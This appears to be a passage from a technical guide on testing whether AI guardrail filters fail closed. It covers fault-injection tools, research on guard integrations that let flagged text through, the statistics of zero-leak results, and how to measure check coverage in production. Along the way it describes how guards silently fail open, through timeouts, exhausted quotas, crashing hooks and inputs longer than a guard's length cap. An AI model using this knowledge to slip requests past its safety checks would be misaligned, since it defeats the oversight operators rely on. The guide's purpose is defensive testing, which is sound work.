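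To set the expected test results, a team can compare its service with *PolicyGuard* (2026), a filter that keeps confidential data out of prompts to coding agents. It blocks the prompt if its classifier takes longer than ten seconds, returns something the program can't interpret, gives an unknown verdict, or can't be reached. Its designers chose this because leaked data can't be recalled, while a false alarm only inconveniences a developer. Their list of blocking conditions doesn't mention skipped or partial checks.

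### Tools and precedents

Suricata, the intrusion detector whose policies for failed inspection appeared earlier, has eight command-line options in its debug mode for simulating failures. Two force a parser error at a chosen position, one for traffic to the server and one for traffic to the client. Four make Suricata act as if it had reached a particular memory limit at a chosen packet. Another simulates a lost packet, and the last stops a list of pending alerts from growing. A developer can replay recorded traffic, trigger a failure at, say, packet 50, and read in the log which policy Suricata applied to that connection. None of the options directly simulates a connection that was already under way, though starting Suricata late should produce one.

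Few AI guards seem to offer anything similar, so a team usually has to cause the failure from outside. General tools can help with the simpler rows. *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* (2026) lists three for software that runs on Kubernetes, a system for managing programs across many machines: the open-source Chaos Mesh and LitmusChaos, and the commercial Gremlin. Chaos Mesh can inject network faults, which should cover refused connections and slow responses. The malformed, skipped and partial replies depend on the format each guard uses, so the team will probably have to write those itself.

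Research on agents has produced several injectors worth copying:

- *ContinuityBench* (2026) tests what happens when a model provider fails in mid-conversation. A fixed list assigns each of 150 conversations a turn at which the provider times out, returns a server error or returns error 429. Two versions of the software then face identical failures, which makes them comparable.
- *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (2026) replaces the results of an agent's tools with empty or incomplete data under a success code, so that the program sees no error. The same approach works for the malformed and partial rows.
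- The injector in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* sits between the agent and its tools, needs no change to the agent, and labels each false response in a header. The tool in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) marks the fault in the record of the run instead. Either way, nobody later mistakes a test for a real outage.

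Ordinary test suites can pass even when the filter isn't running. Promptfoo's testing tool has an assertion called `guardrails`, which passes when the service doesn't report the text as flagged, so a harmless question passes whether Model Armor cleared it or never ran. The opposite assertion, `not-guardrails`, passes only if the service flags the text, so a test with a prompt that Model Armor must flag catches the outage. According to Promptfoo, neither assertion proves that a policy set to inspect without blocking stopped anything. Its guide treats partial, failed and skipped checks as "indeterminate rather than clean", because a successful response doesn't prove that screening ran.

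*Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) gives the same advice about hooks, the user's own scripts that Claude Code runs at set moments, such as before it uses a tool. It tells users to "test the failure path, not only the block". At most of these moments, a hook that crashes lets the action go ahead unless the user has set `onFailure` to "block", and some kinds of hook ignore that setting. A user who writes a hook to stop dangerous commands and tries it on one dangerous command will see it work, but won't learn what happens when it crashes.

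Customers can't put a stand-in between the provider's platform and its filter when the connection is inside the provider's cloud, as when Google's platform calls Model Armor or Azure OpenAI runs its own filter. They can instead put one between the application and the provider, and have it return the reply that the provider documents for a failed filter. The application passes if it withholds the model's answer.

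### What researchers have tested so far

No arXiv study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have made an AI guard fail in the ways listed above and counted how many applications let the request through. The injectors described here disturb tools, messages between agents and calls to main models. *Guardrails as Infrastructure* (2026) covers a layer that enforces policy on an agent's tool calls, but it injects faults into the tools rather than the layer. Zhou and colleagues did make real guards time out with hostile text, but they chose whether their test program then allowed or blocked the action. Their experiment measures the damage from each choice, not which choice deployed products make.

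The closest work is *Monitor-Validity Failures* (Liao, 2026), which tested guard integrations with harmless markers. Liao found published repairs to open-source AI software and sent the same marker to the version just before each repair and to the repaired version. The test checked separately whether the guard received the marker and whether the software then blocked it.

In an example from NeMo Guardrails, the detector found the marker and returned a positive result, but the framework had no code to block the text in response, so the text went through. Liao confirmed 18 such failures in 11 groups of projects, including LiteLLM and Promptfoo itself. Fourteen of them affected a decision to block, interrupt or limit something. In a closer comparison of five cases, the ordinary functional tests passed on all five, and checking only whether the guard saw the marker would have missed the fault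 in two.

The collection doesn't show how common these failures are, because Liao built it from existing repairs. A random batch of 55 merged code changes contained no such failures, and a later review of 300 recent changes confirmed one. Liao also did not inject faults into the guards, and excluded cases in which the older version crashed visibly or failed closed. The study therefore supports using markers but provides no evidence about timeouts or quotas.

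Liao's method suggests testing each row of the matrix separately on every route. Liao puts the marker in only one place, such as an image field or a nested tool call, because if it appeared everywhere, the filter would catch it on another route and hide the gap. A service that accepts chat messages, files, tool results and streamed replies has four routes, so the ten rows become 40 tests. Defaults change between versions, as they did in AISIX, so the team should rerun all 40 after every update to the gateway, the guard or the library between them. A program can run them in minutes.

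### What a clean result shows

Suppose that no marker gets through in *n* trials. If each trial leaks independently with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no leak at all is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n* when *n* is large

| Trials, no leaks | 95% upper bound on the leak rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
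| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If 300 random trials produce no leaks, a team can be fairly confident that the leak rate in such trials is below about 1%. But if the team spread those trials evenly across the ten rows of the matrix, it tested each fault only 30 times, and the upper bound on the leak rate for any single fault is 9.5%.

Injecting faults at random produces few trials of the rare ones. The "mild" profile in *Guardrails as Infrastructure* gives a call a 1% chance of hitting a rate limit and a 3% chance of timing out. A team that borrowed it for a guard and sent 300 requests would see about three rate-limit errors. Even if none of the three leaked, that result would be compatible with a leak rate of 63%. Triggering each fault deliberately gives far more information for the same number of requests.

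Repeating an identical test adds little if the program always does the same thing. One refused connection will show how the code handles one, and 299 more will mostly confirm it. Repetition helps when the outcome depends on timing, such as when a verdict arrives close to the time limit or 40 checks compete for the last of a quota.

The bound also depends on the pool of requests the team samples from. The guard described at the start fails on every request over 8,000 tokens. If one ordinary request in 1,000 is that long, a team that tests 300 requests picked at random from ordinary traffic has a 74% chance of picking no long ones. The test would probably find no failures, even though anyone could bypass the service by sending a long text. The matrix therefore has rows for length.

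A clean test result shows nothing about faults that nobody tried. Cloudflare's emergency switch had worked many times before an untested case caused the December outage.

### Measuring coverage in production

Tests show how a service behaves under faults that the team thought of. A running service also needs a measure that falls whenever checks go missing, whatever the cause:

coverage = completed checks / requests served

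A check counts as completed if the guard read the whole input and returned "allow" before the answer went out. A request counts as served if the main model's answer reached the user. An operator should count completed checks from the guard's replies and served requests from the main model's own log or bill, because a guard that is never called records no errors. In the earlier example of 400 throttled calls out of 1,000, AWS's error count would stay at zero, but dividing completed checks by served requests gives 60%.

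Long documents complicate the count because each may need many calls to the guard. Suppose 100 requests include two documents that need 45 calls each. If the guard completes those 90 calls and checks none of the other 98 requests, dividing calls by requests still gives a coverage of 90%. The operator should therefore count each request once, and only if every piece of it passed. For an agent, the unit to count is each step that needs a check.

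Measured coverage also depends on the length of the measurement period. If a quota runs out for 50 seconds under steady traffic, coverage is 17% for that minute, 98.6% for the hour and 99.94% for the day. An alert on the daily figure would probably never go off.

A service that fails closed should have exactly 100% coverage, so even one request served without a completed check is a defect and worth an alert. Coverage stays at 100% even when the guard is down and every user gets a refusal, so the operator also has to watch the number of refusals caused by failed checks.

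A service that fails open on purpose needs a threshold for lost coverage, and a small attack can stay under it. If someone sends 100 long harmful requests among a million, total coverage drops by 0.01 percentage points. Measuring coverage separately by length, route and customer makes the gap visible. In the example with the 8,000-token guard, coverage of requests over that length is zero every day, even when nobody is exploiting the gap.

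This measure can miss silent truncation unless the guard reports how much of the input it read. To cover that case, a test account can send a text at the length cap on every route once an hour, ending with a marker that the guard should block. The operator gets an alert if an answer comes back.
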